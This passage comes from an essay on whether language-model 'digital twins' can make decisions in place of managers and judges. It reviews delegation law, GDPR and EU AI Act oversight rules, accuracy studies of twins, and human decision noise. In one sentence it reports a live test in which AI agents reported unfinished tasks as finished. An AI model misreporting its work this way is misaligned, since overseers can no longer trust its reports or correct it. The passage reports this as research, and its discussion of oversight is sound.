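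Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), agrees with Huq and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions. He points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is good evidence about disputes over online purchases, but someone facing prison has much more reason to want a person to listen to them.

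Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines must improve on it, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A perfect twin would reproduce the effect of those considerations on the decision, so the objection applies to it only if they matter in the process of deciding, apart from the result.

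Huq describes how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to favour human review, though a twin of that person might have given the same careful second look that protected her.

Other scholars would keep the protection but change its form. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge AI decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing European right has achieved none of the goals people had for it, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other ways to foster human agency.

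A prompt human appeal would give the burglar someone to talk to before he had served much of his sentence. An engineer whose conference request the twin refused could ask the manager to reconsider once the manager was back. Huq observes that people shape every machine decision at some stage, so the dispute is about when they get involved. The claim to be heard seems to justify having a person available on request, soon enough to matter, but not having a person decide every case.

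### The freedom to change one's mind

The judge has sentenced 40 young burglars, most of them to about three years. This burglar's file might convince her that she has been too harsh. Her record shows that she usually gives three years, but she has to decide whether to keep doing so.

A perfect twin would predict the change and sentence him to two years. The judge might well agree when she read the file, but she would be approving a conclusion instead of reasoning her way to it, and she might have questioned her own draft more readily than a finished judgment.

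The longer a twin decides cases in a judge's place, the harder it becomes to say whom it should match. Suppose it handles 200 cases a year alone. Hearing those cases might have made the judge more lenient, but without them she may be as strict as ever. When those two versions of her would disagree, the twin must match either the actual judge, who hasn't learned from the cases, or a hypothetical one who has.

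When a twin decides a judge's cases, the legal system can make up for her lost chance to reconsider more easily than she can. Huq accepts that human discretion helps law develop, but he points out that a political system can place the power to revise it elsewhere. For example, an appeal court could reduce sentences for young burglars even if every trial judge used a twin. The trial judge would still lose her own chance to reconsider, though hearing some of the cases herself might restore it. The argument therefore justifies leaving a share of the decisions to judges, but it doesn't establish how large that share should be.

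### What a principal must settle beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a philosophical account of how people could stay responsible without making every decision. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and occasional checks of overall patterns would catch some harms too late.

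In one version, each of the secretary's decisions to decline a meeting is reasonable on its own. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about her students and would never have chosen that pattern.

Baum and colleagues want her to write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, and the manager from the earlier sections could fill them in like this:

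- **Purposes.** The twin should keep spending within budget and help staff develop, and staff development comes first when the two conflict.
- **Boundaries.** It may approve travel and equipment, but it may not sign contracts or open personnel files.
- **Considerations.** Where no rule settles a case, it should favour junior engineers and remember that the company has promised equal access to training.
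- **Triggers for asking.** It must hand over any request that is large or unlike earlier ones, and report if refusals start to fall on one group.

Afterwards she compares what the twin did with the agenda, finds what she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda. She still has to step in, and the agenda sets in advance when the twin must call her.

For this to work, the system must keep her reasons together with their exceptions rather than reduce them to a list of rules. It must also leave records that she can realistically read and compare with the agenda, and apply her changes promptly when she revises a reason. An accurate twin could fail all three conditions. If it learned only from her past rulings, it may contain no statement of her reasons, and changing one of them might require retraining it.

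If she does all this, she remains responsible in a sense that Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. She owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. If the AI secretary leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she can't answer for the leak because she had no opportunity to prevent it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she chose her precautions. She can owe an explanation without deserving blame, and she may have a good excuse. If the system ignored a sensible agenda, the company that supplied it must answer too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

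This is a good answer to the argument from responsibility, and the regular inspections partly answer the argument from revision, since they show her commitments she didn't know she had. The account answers the other two arguments less well. It assumes that the principal was entitled to delegate. It allows affected people to demand an explanation, but leaves it to institutions to give them the standing and resources to do so.

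Baum and colleagues also concede that agendas and inspection records can become paperwork that gives people no control. They cite a live test in which agents reported unfinished tasks as finished, and they suspect that current systems don't meet the three conditions. For high-risk uses, they would postpone deployment until systems do.

### Delegation that people already accept

People often delegate decisions. A power of attorney can let a cousin sell someone's house, a shareholder can appoint a proxy to vote her shares, and a standing order pays the rent every month. If a woman's consent can give her cousin authority over her house, it can presumably also give authority to a twin that predicts her choices far better than the cousin does.

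This reply seems right about decisions she is entitled to delegate. The cousin's authority comes from her consent, not from his skill at predicting her. By the same reasoning, a mediocre twin she has authorised has a better claim to act for her than a perfect one she hasn't.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sets out the American rules for human agents. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and under her control, stays within the authority she gave, interprets her instructions reasonably, and must sometimes ask her what she meant. A twin that defers when it is unsure could do much of this. But the law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations. The cousin owes her loyalty, and she can sue him if he cheats her, but a twin can owe her nothing. A standing order avoids the problem because the bank only carries out a choice she has already made.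 A twin makes choices she hasn't considered, so a general instruction to "do what I would do" is very different from a standing order.

Her consent also isn't enough to give the twin a power that somebody else entrusted to her. Under the rules Kolt describes, an agent normally may appoint a subagent only if the principal agrees, or in an emergency when nobody can reach the principal. The manager's budget belongs to the company, so by the same principle the company has to approve the twin. A judge gets her power from the state, so she may ask a clerk for a draft but can't let him pass sentence, however well he predicts her decisions.

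The law reserves some decisions for the person concerned, even when they don't involve anyone's property or office. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people appoint an attorney to decide about their medical care if they lose capacity, including life-sustaining treatment if the document expressly says so. Yet nobody may consent to marriage or sex on their behalf or decide how they vote in a public election, although a voter who has capacity can appoint a proxy to cast her ballot. Delaware company law similarly lets shareholders vote by proxy but generally doesn't let directors do so, because each director owes the company their own judgement.

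The law lets someone delegate a choice about life support but not the decision to marry, so it doesn't simply reserve the gravest decisions for the person concerned. That matters for twins that advise on treatment or cast votes, which researchers have begun to test.

Huq thinks the US constitutional right to a jury would probably bar a machine from deciding guilt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

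### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice. The list also includes employment, so a twin that chose whom to hire or dismiss would probably qualify, while one that only checked taxi receipts probably would not.

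The obligations don't apply yet. Under amendments made in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Providers will then have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The Act deals with accuracy in a separate article, so a perfectly accurate system would still have to meet the oversight requirements in Article 14.

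Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision, except for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hiring twin could therefore comply while deciding many cases alone, if competent people watched it and could step in. Baum and colleagues argue that a written agenda can form part of such oversight, though no settled interpretation confirms this. The judge's twin would have more trouble, because nobody could stop it while she slept and the Act's preamble states that the final decision in court must remain human.

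Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) interprets this as a prohibition with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally keeps safeguards. For contracts and consent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

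Article 22 makes no exception for accurate systems. It protects the engineer whom the manager's twin dismisses, so the consent that counts is his, not hers. A refused conference request would rarely be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Criminal sentencing comes under a separate EU directive, which likewise forbids solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

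A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having the twin recommend and the manager decide. If she considers each case herself, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A twin's recommendation could count in the same way if the manager nearly always followed it. The better the twin's record, the more inclined she would be to follow it, so its accuracy could bring it under Article 22.

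Britain's rules have diverged from the EU's since it left. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), British law now permits most solely automated decisions by default and keeps the stricter rule for those that use especially sensitive data. The people affected must still be able to learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company there could let an accurate twin make the initial decision, but it would still need a person available to review it on request.

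## How closely present twins match their people

If present twins match their people closely, and each new language model improves the match, this would most strengthen the view that a twin can stand in for its manager. It would also strengthen the case for deferral, because a more accurate twin should have fewer requests to pass on. Sceptics would have to base their case on rare requests and changing conditions. The evidence would not weaken the view that a person must decide regardless of accuracy.

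In the best-known results, twins match people's answers at least 85 per cent as well as people match their own answers when asked again. Much of that score comes from questions that most people answer alike, which a model can get right without knowing anything about the person.

### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues first ran their twins of 1,052 Americans on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the first version of Park and colleagues' paper reported that the twins reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

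For the latest version, Park and colleagues reran the test on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. They left the answers they were testing out of each prompt and removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. On the remaining 150 questions, they got these results:

| What the prediction uses | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
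| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview twins' normalised accuracy is 0.87 (69.4 ÷ 79.5), barely higher than the 0.85 from GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers revised their analysis between the two versions. Adding survey answers raises the interview twins' score to 0.92.

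However, a baseline that always gives the most common answer, using no information about the individual, has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. People's own consistency is 20.2 points above that baseline. The interview twins close half of that gap (10.1 points), and the combined twins close about two thirds (13.5 points).

The combined twins capture something about their people. In a check on 200 participants, they agreed with the person they modelled on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, on 64 per cent. Twins given only demographics were closer to the generic simulation (75 per cent) than to their own person (61 per cent).

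A company might get most of this benefit with less than two hours of a manager's time. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Sometimes the model finds an answer that the person gave in passing, and it can also infer one. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

The twins performed worst in the part of the study closest to real decisions. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else, and could earn a bonus of up to $10 depending on their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21 on average. Twins with both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, and twins with only demographics by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off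 by 0.28, so the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions.

Park and colleagues trace this failure to the twins' tendency to choose what earns the most money. They suggest that interviews may show what people say they value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The same could happen with a manager who talks at length about developing junior staff and then refuses their requests whenever the budget is tight. (Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people.)

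### Twins built from questionnaires

Toubia and colleagues ran the twins in *Twin-2K-500* on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The twins of the 2,058 participants were 71.7 per cent accurate on the tasks held back for testing. People repeated their own answers with 81.7 per cent accuracy, so the twins' normalised accuracy, the ratio of the two figures, was 0.88. Many of the tasks were classic experiments on biases in judgement, and the twins reproduced about half of the effects.

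Peng and colleagues, a team based mostly at Columbia University that included Toubia, then set a harder test. They registered plans for 19 new studies in advance and invited the same participants, of whom 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share an article. They put the same questions to each participant's twin, now running on GPT-4.1.

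| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving twins the full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving them demographic facts such as age, income and political party, and the difference is not statistically significant. The full record improved the correlation more, so twins that had it were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers. On a question about feeling a lack of control, for example, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

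That question was an exception. The average correlation of 0.197 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence, and nobody would use a manager's height to judge how clever she is. (GPT-4.1 scores above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

### Correcting for chance

Dividing the twins' accuracy in this mega-study by people's retest accuracy gives a normalised accuracy of 0.748 ÷ 0.817, or 0.92. But random answers would score 0.77 by the same division. Subtracting the random score from both figures gives a more informative result:

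(0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (0.817 − 0.629) = 0.119 ÷ 0.188 = 0.63

The twins therefore cover about 63 per cent of the distance between random answers and human consistency.

Most of the match between twins and their people doesn't depend on information about the individual. GPT-4.1 scores 0.734 with no personal information, because it can predict roughly how people tend to answer. Adding the full survey record raises that score by 0.014 out of a possible 0.083, or 17 per cent of the possible gain. Compared with the demographic twins, the full record adds 0.002 out of a possible 0.071, or about 3 per cent.

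These percentages are rough because Toubia and colleagues measured the retest figure of 0.817 on questions in their own survey, while participants in the mega-study answered each question only once. If people are less consistent on the mega-study's questions, the twins are closer to the limit than they appear. With a retest accuracy of 0.78, for instance, the 63 per cent would become 79 per cent. For the original *Twin-2K-500* study, the accuracy, random and retest figures all come from the same tasks, and the same calculation gives about 56 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

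### Telling one person from another

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between people's personality traits and those of their combined twins on Claude Opus 5.5. This correlation measures patterns within each person, while the mega-study's 0.197 on GPT-4.1 measures differences between people, so the two aren't comparable.

Twins that had only demographics already reached 0.73 on the personality test. Ahn and colleagues also calculated the within-person correlation for the mega-study, where the twins on GPT-4.1 averaged 0.35. Predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question did better, at 0.42, although it can't distinguish one person from another.

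Ahn and colleagues also tested how accurately they could predict a person's answer from the other participants' average answer to the same question. The average was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets they examined. In *Twin-2K-500*, it was 75.6 per cent accurate, against 72.7 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini in their reconstruction of the test. In the mega-study, it was 76.9 per cent accurate, against 75.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 on the questions they kept.

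The comparison slightly favours the average, because it is calculated from other people's answers to the question, which the twins never see. A company couldn't calculate an average for a question that nobody had yet faced. Still, if 200 managers have already ruled on the same standard request, their average may predict the next manager's ruling better than her twin does.

A twin is worth having only if it can predict how its person differs from the average. Suppose managers rate a conference request 4 out of 7 on average, and one manager rates it 6. She is 2 points above the average, and a twin that answers 4 misses that difference entirely. In *Twin-2K-500*, the GPT-4.1-mini twins predicted about 5 per cent of the variation in such differences.

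Ahn and colleagues' estimates imply that most of what the twins miss is a lasting feature of the person rather than noise that no model could predict. Using 49 questions that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart, they estimate that 61 per cent of the variation is stable and 39 per cent is noise.

About nine tenths of that stable variation is specific to the question, as when a manager is generous about conferences but strict about monitors. Little of it comes from some people giving higher answers in general. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. The twins' small success depended on matching predictions to the right person, since it almost disappeared when the researchers swapped predictions between participants in the mega-study.

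Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 seem to conflict with this, since their combined twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The newer model probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, matched 69.0 per cent of answers when given the same interviews and surveys, without any extra training. That is still almost 10 points above the most common answer.

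A better explanation is that Park and colleagues' data were closer in topic to their questions. Their interviews covered politics, family and work, as does the General Social Survey. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference within *Twin-2K-500*. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific variation. On 29 questions about other matters, they recovered less than 1 per cent, even though people's answers were about as stable. A twin built from the manager's rulings on travel might therefore be good on travel requests but nearly generic on hiring.

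### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' errors often go in the same direction, so they would not cancel out over many decisions as random errors largely would. The first distortion, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, but by 0.252 from its own person's answer.

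When twins differ from the generic model, their answers tend towards stereotypes. Those answers were only 0.132 away from the answers of twins given nothing but demographics. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A company that tested its twins on senior managers could therefore overestimate how well twins would work for everyone else.

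The twins also showed ideological biases. They expressed more trust in other people and more comfort with hiring algorithms than the people they represented did. A twin biased toward hiring algorithms would be a poor choice to decide whether the manager's department should buy hiring software.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew more than their people about fees and surcharges, and they were more likely to choose the answer a statistician would approve of. They also favoured whichever option was the default in a well-known scenario about organ donation, a famous human bias that their own people didn't show there. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, the participants favoured the default and the twins didn't. Peng and colleagues think the twins had probably absorbed the published organ donation result from their training data.

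Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same excess rationality in other models. In one scenario, roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because it carries a small risk. Among twins running on five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, refusal rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent.

Whether this is a fault depends on the kind of twin. The manager might welcome a reflective twin that ignores a misleading discount, but a same-answer twin should be misled by it whenever she would be.

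Richer data can reduce some of these distortions. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 twins built from both interviews and surveys reversed the first two distortions, agreeing more with the people they modeled than with a generic or demographic prediction. Their accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. In the economic games, however, the twins remained just as hyper-rational. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers, the model went from too selfish to too generous.

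### What newer models and better data changed

Newer models have improved digital twins less than their progress on other tasks might suggest. Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Their best result came from making GPT-4.1's output less random, which raised its accuracy to 0.752 and its correlation to 0.232.

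They also tried Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older Llama model from Meta, or because the mega-study's questions differed too much from Centaur's training data.

Zhang and Ma ran the *Twin-2K-500* tests on several newer models and found accuracies from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent. DeepSeek V3-0324 was the most accurate, roughly equalling the original result from GPT-4.1-mini. The models differed more in how many of 16 experimental effects they reproduced. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, DeepSeek V3-0324 seven, and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it five. So a model can become better at showing typical human biases without becoming more accurate about individuals.

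Improving the data has helped more reliably, provided the data are relevant. When Zhang and Ma used twins to predict people's answers to personality questions, twins with full records did best, but twins with only the most relevant part did nearly as well. Twins with only demographics did much worse. For the manager's twin, 100 of her past spending decisions would probably help more than 500 answers about her personality.

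Some evidence suggests that the *Twin-2K-500* records don't contain enough information to predict the mega-study's outcomes well. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same records and up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Ahn and colleagues' statistical model, which also learned from other participants' answers, predicted 15 per cent of the variation in departures on the original *Twin-2K-500* questions, about three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. Better methods could therefore improve predictions from the records, but the room for improvement seems much smaller on the new questions.

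Training a language model on people's answers has had mixed results. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' self-reports and answers, then tested it on other participants. It matched 75.2 per cent of their answers on the General Social Survey, the best result on that survey and 2.4 points above Claude Opus 5.5. But its training data included answers to the same questions used in the test.

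Training seems to help much less with new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had trained on 170 social science studies. One variant predicted 7.6 per cent of the variation in people's departures on those studies, but only 0.7 per cent on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, predicted 1.8 per cent on the new studies. In the mega-study, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's, but those answers reflected less of what distinguishes one person from another.

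Branwen says language models imitate him poorly because they have been trained to be polite assistants. *Synthetic Personalities* cites results from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, that partly support this. Across several model families, training after the initial text-prediction stage made models less like people. Adding a description of the person to an ordinary chat model's prompt didn't improve its predictions of individuals on that benchmark. These results suggest that a chatbot is a poor starting point for a twin, but they don't show that Branwen's continually trained twin would work.

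*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether twins' answers could replace some of the people in a study without making its results less precise. Suppose a researcher planned to survey 1,000 people but reached only 900. Extra twins can make up for the missing tenth only if the squared correlation between twins' and people's answers is above 0.1, which requires a correlation above about 0.32. The correlation has to hold among people in the same experimental condition, because twins can predict the difference between conditions without predicting how individuals within each condition differ.

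Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 experiments in *Twin-2K-500*, using the GPT-4.1-mini twins. The highest was 0.26 and the median was 0.028. One experiment tested framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. The average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation was 0.003. A company could have learned from these twins that wording affects managers' choices in general, but not which managers would choose differently from the rest.

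They also tried six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a topic that should suit twins better. Newer models and richer profiles improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Many of the models tested had low average errors while staying close to generic expectations about how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

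These results give little reason to expect that twins will soon stand in for people on questions unlike those in their records. The results on Claude Opus 5.5 are a good reason not to treat the mega-study as the limit of what twins can do, since they show that twins can capture a lot about individuals when the data fit the questions. Even there, the combined twins fell about seven percentage points short of people's own consistency, which is itself well below 100 per cent because people contradict themselves.

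### What surveys leave untested

A survey gives the twin and the person the same question and all the information they need to answer it, so it can't show how much worse a twin would do without something the person knows, such as a rumour about a supplier. Most survey questions also don't depend on earlier answers, so errors don't build up as they can in a negotiation.

Most survey answers have no consequences for the person giving them. The main exception was Park and colleagues' economic games, where the stakes were at most $10 and the extra personal data didn't make the twins more accurate. Peng and colleagues also found that twins' answers correlated less with their people's on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, and the twins seemed more inclined to give the acceptable ones. A twin built from what a manager says about herself probably won't reproduce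 any quiet favouritism towards the people she has lunch with.

Average accuracy on a survey also doesn't show whether a twin's errors would be the serious ones, or whether the twin could have identified which answers to leave to the person.

Surveys taken over a few weeks can't show whether a twin stays accurate as its person's views change. Zhang and Ma studied this using repeated surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time made little consistent difference to how well the twins predicted people's answers. A twin may therefore need new rulings from the manager, not just the news, to stay accurate when she changes her mind.

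In one respect, though, surveys may be harder for a twin than the manager's job, because researchers deliberately keep people's answers to the test questions out of the twin's prompt. The manager's twin would often have her past decisions on nearly identical requests, and Ahn and colleagues found that people's earlier answers to the same question are far more informative than everything else in their records. Company rules would also make many of her decisions predictable. Her twin could therefore easily do better on taxi receipts than any of the twins in these studies did on surveys.

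However, approving receipts that follow the rules hardly requires a model of her in particular. Her own twin would be most useful for requests that she and another sensible manager would decide differently, which are the cases present twins capture least well. Researchers have begun to test twins on triage, medical treatment and voting, where a wrong answer could do real harm. For spending approvals, a company could build a twin from one year of the manager's rulings and check whether it predicts her rulings in the next year better than the average manager's decisions would. None of the studies above did this.

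## How closely people match themselves

In the two largest studies of digital twins, people who answered the same questions again within weeks reproduced their own answers with only about 80 per cent accuracy. Some of the mismatch between a twin and the manager it models therefore comes from her own answers varying. Some of that variation is random and some reflects real changes of mind, and a twin should probably treat the two differently.

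### Agreeing with someone more than she agrees with herself

A program that always gives a manager's usual answer can agree with her more often than she agrees with herself. Suppose she approves 80 per cent of requests of a certain kind, and nothing in the requests explains why she refuses the rest. If she rules on the same request twice, her two rulings will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A program that copies her by approving at random 80 per cent of the time also matches her 68 per cent of the time, while one that always approves matches her 80 per cent of the time.

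The program scores higher even though it never refuses anything. For 100 such requests at $900 each, the manager and her copy would each spend about $72,000, and the program would spend $90,000.

A twin can therefore match her rulings more often than she repeats them herself, but her repeat rate alone doesn't show how much more often. Suppose she repeats 80 per cent of her yes-or-no rulings. She might decide 60 per cent of requests the same way every time and the other 40 per cent by coin toss, in which case a twin that couldn't predict the tosses could score at most 80 per cent. Or she might give her usual answer 89 per cent of the time on every request, in which case a twin that always gave that answer would score 89 per cent.

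A twin could also match her rulings more often than she repeats them and still make serious mistakes. Suppose she always decides 60 of 100 requests the same way, and gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time on the other 40, which are borderline. If she ruled on all 100 again, she would repeat about 87 of her rulings. A twin that always gave her usual answer on the borderline requests would match about 32 of her 40 rulings there. Even if it approved four forged invoices that she would always refuse, it could match about 88 of her 100 rulings, slightly more than she would repeat herself.

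### How often people change their answers

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a person's variation from one occasion to the next "occasion noise". To measure it, researchers can give someone the same case twice without mentioning the repeat.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier and again decided whether the two prints came from the same finger. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their decisions that the prints matched and 90.1 per cent of their decisions that the prints didn't match. When examiners changed a decision, they mostly moved to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer.

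The changes were concentrated in particular pairs, and examiners were less consistent on comparisons they had rated difficult. Ulery and colleagues attributed much of the variation to forcing borderline cases into categories. Examiners were much less likely to repeat wrong answers than right ones. They repeated only 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions of true matches and none of their false matches, though there were only four false matches to repeat. A twin that learned each examiner's first answers would have learned many errors that the examiner wouldn't make again.

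Moral choices vary too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in factors such as the years of life they would gain, how many elderly relatives depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the facts shuffled to hide the repetition. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

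On three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, participants gave their own usual answer about 99 per cent of the time or more, on average. On the three controversial pairs, they gave it 86 to 88 per cent of the time (comparable to the 80 per cent in the example above). Allowing for how widely participants differed, this implies that two of a person's answers to the same controversial question agreed roughly 80 per cent of the time (comparable to the 68 per cent in the example). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

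Close choices seem to explain this inconsistency better than carelessness does. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2 per cent of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people wavered most between patients whose weighted totals were nearly equal.

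The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. This surprisingly small difference probably understates how distinctive people are, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on only one session each. Even a perfectly consistent fixed rule scored only 88.6 per cent when the researchers tested it with the one-session procedure.

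A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar variation. Over three to five sessions, its 404 participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. None of them was allocating a real kidney, and doctors who do might be more consistent. But the fingerprint examiners were experts working on material that most of them considered typical of casework, and they still changed about one decision in ten.

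### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

If some of the variation in a person's decisions is noise, a model of that person that leaves out the noise might decide better than the person. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, and they were testing it more than half a century before anyone built a digital twin from a language model.

The classic test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. He built these models without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then checked both the clinicians and the models against those diagnoses.

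| What makes the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The gain is small, but 86 per cent of the models outperformed the clinician they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients (86 people) and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the clinician in 72 per cent of comparisons. The manager decides about 86 requests in two weeks.

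His explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction make him rate the same patient differently on different occasions, and this inconsistency can only make him less accurate. The model keeps his general policy and applies it the same way each time. It also keeps his misconceptions. The least accurate clinician's correlation was 0.14, and his model's was only 0.16. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling a typical one, because it cancels some of their individual quirks as well as their inconsistency, but it requires every clinician to read every file.

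Robyn Dawes found something similar in *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), where he compared an admissions committee's judgements with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. Either of two conventional pieces of information about applicants, used alone, predicted those ratings better than the committee did. Dawes concluded that the committee's attempts to assess other qualities had made its judgements worse. Kaufmann and Wittmann report in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) that a model of the committee outperformed the committee itself by 0.06 in correlation.

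### Why the model can win

Suppose the manager rates how likely suppliers are to deliver on time, using their past delays, their prices and their distance from the office. Psychologists call such pieces of information cues. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, splits the accuracy of her ratings into four parts:

- **G** is how closely her weighting of the cues matches the best weighting.
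- **Re** is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts delivery.
- **Rs** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her ratings. It falls when she is inconsistent.
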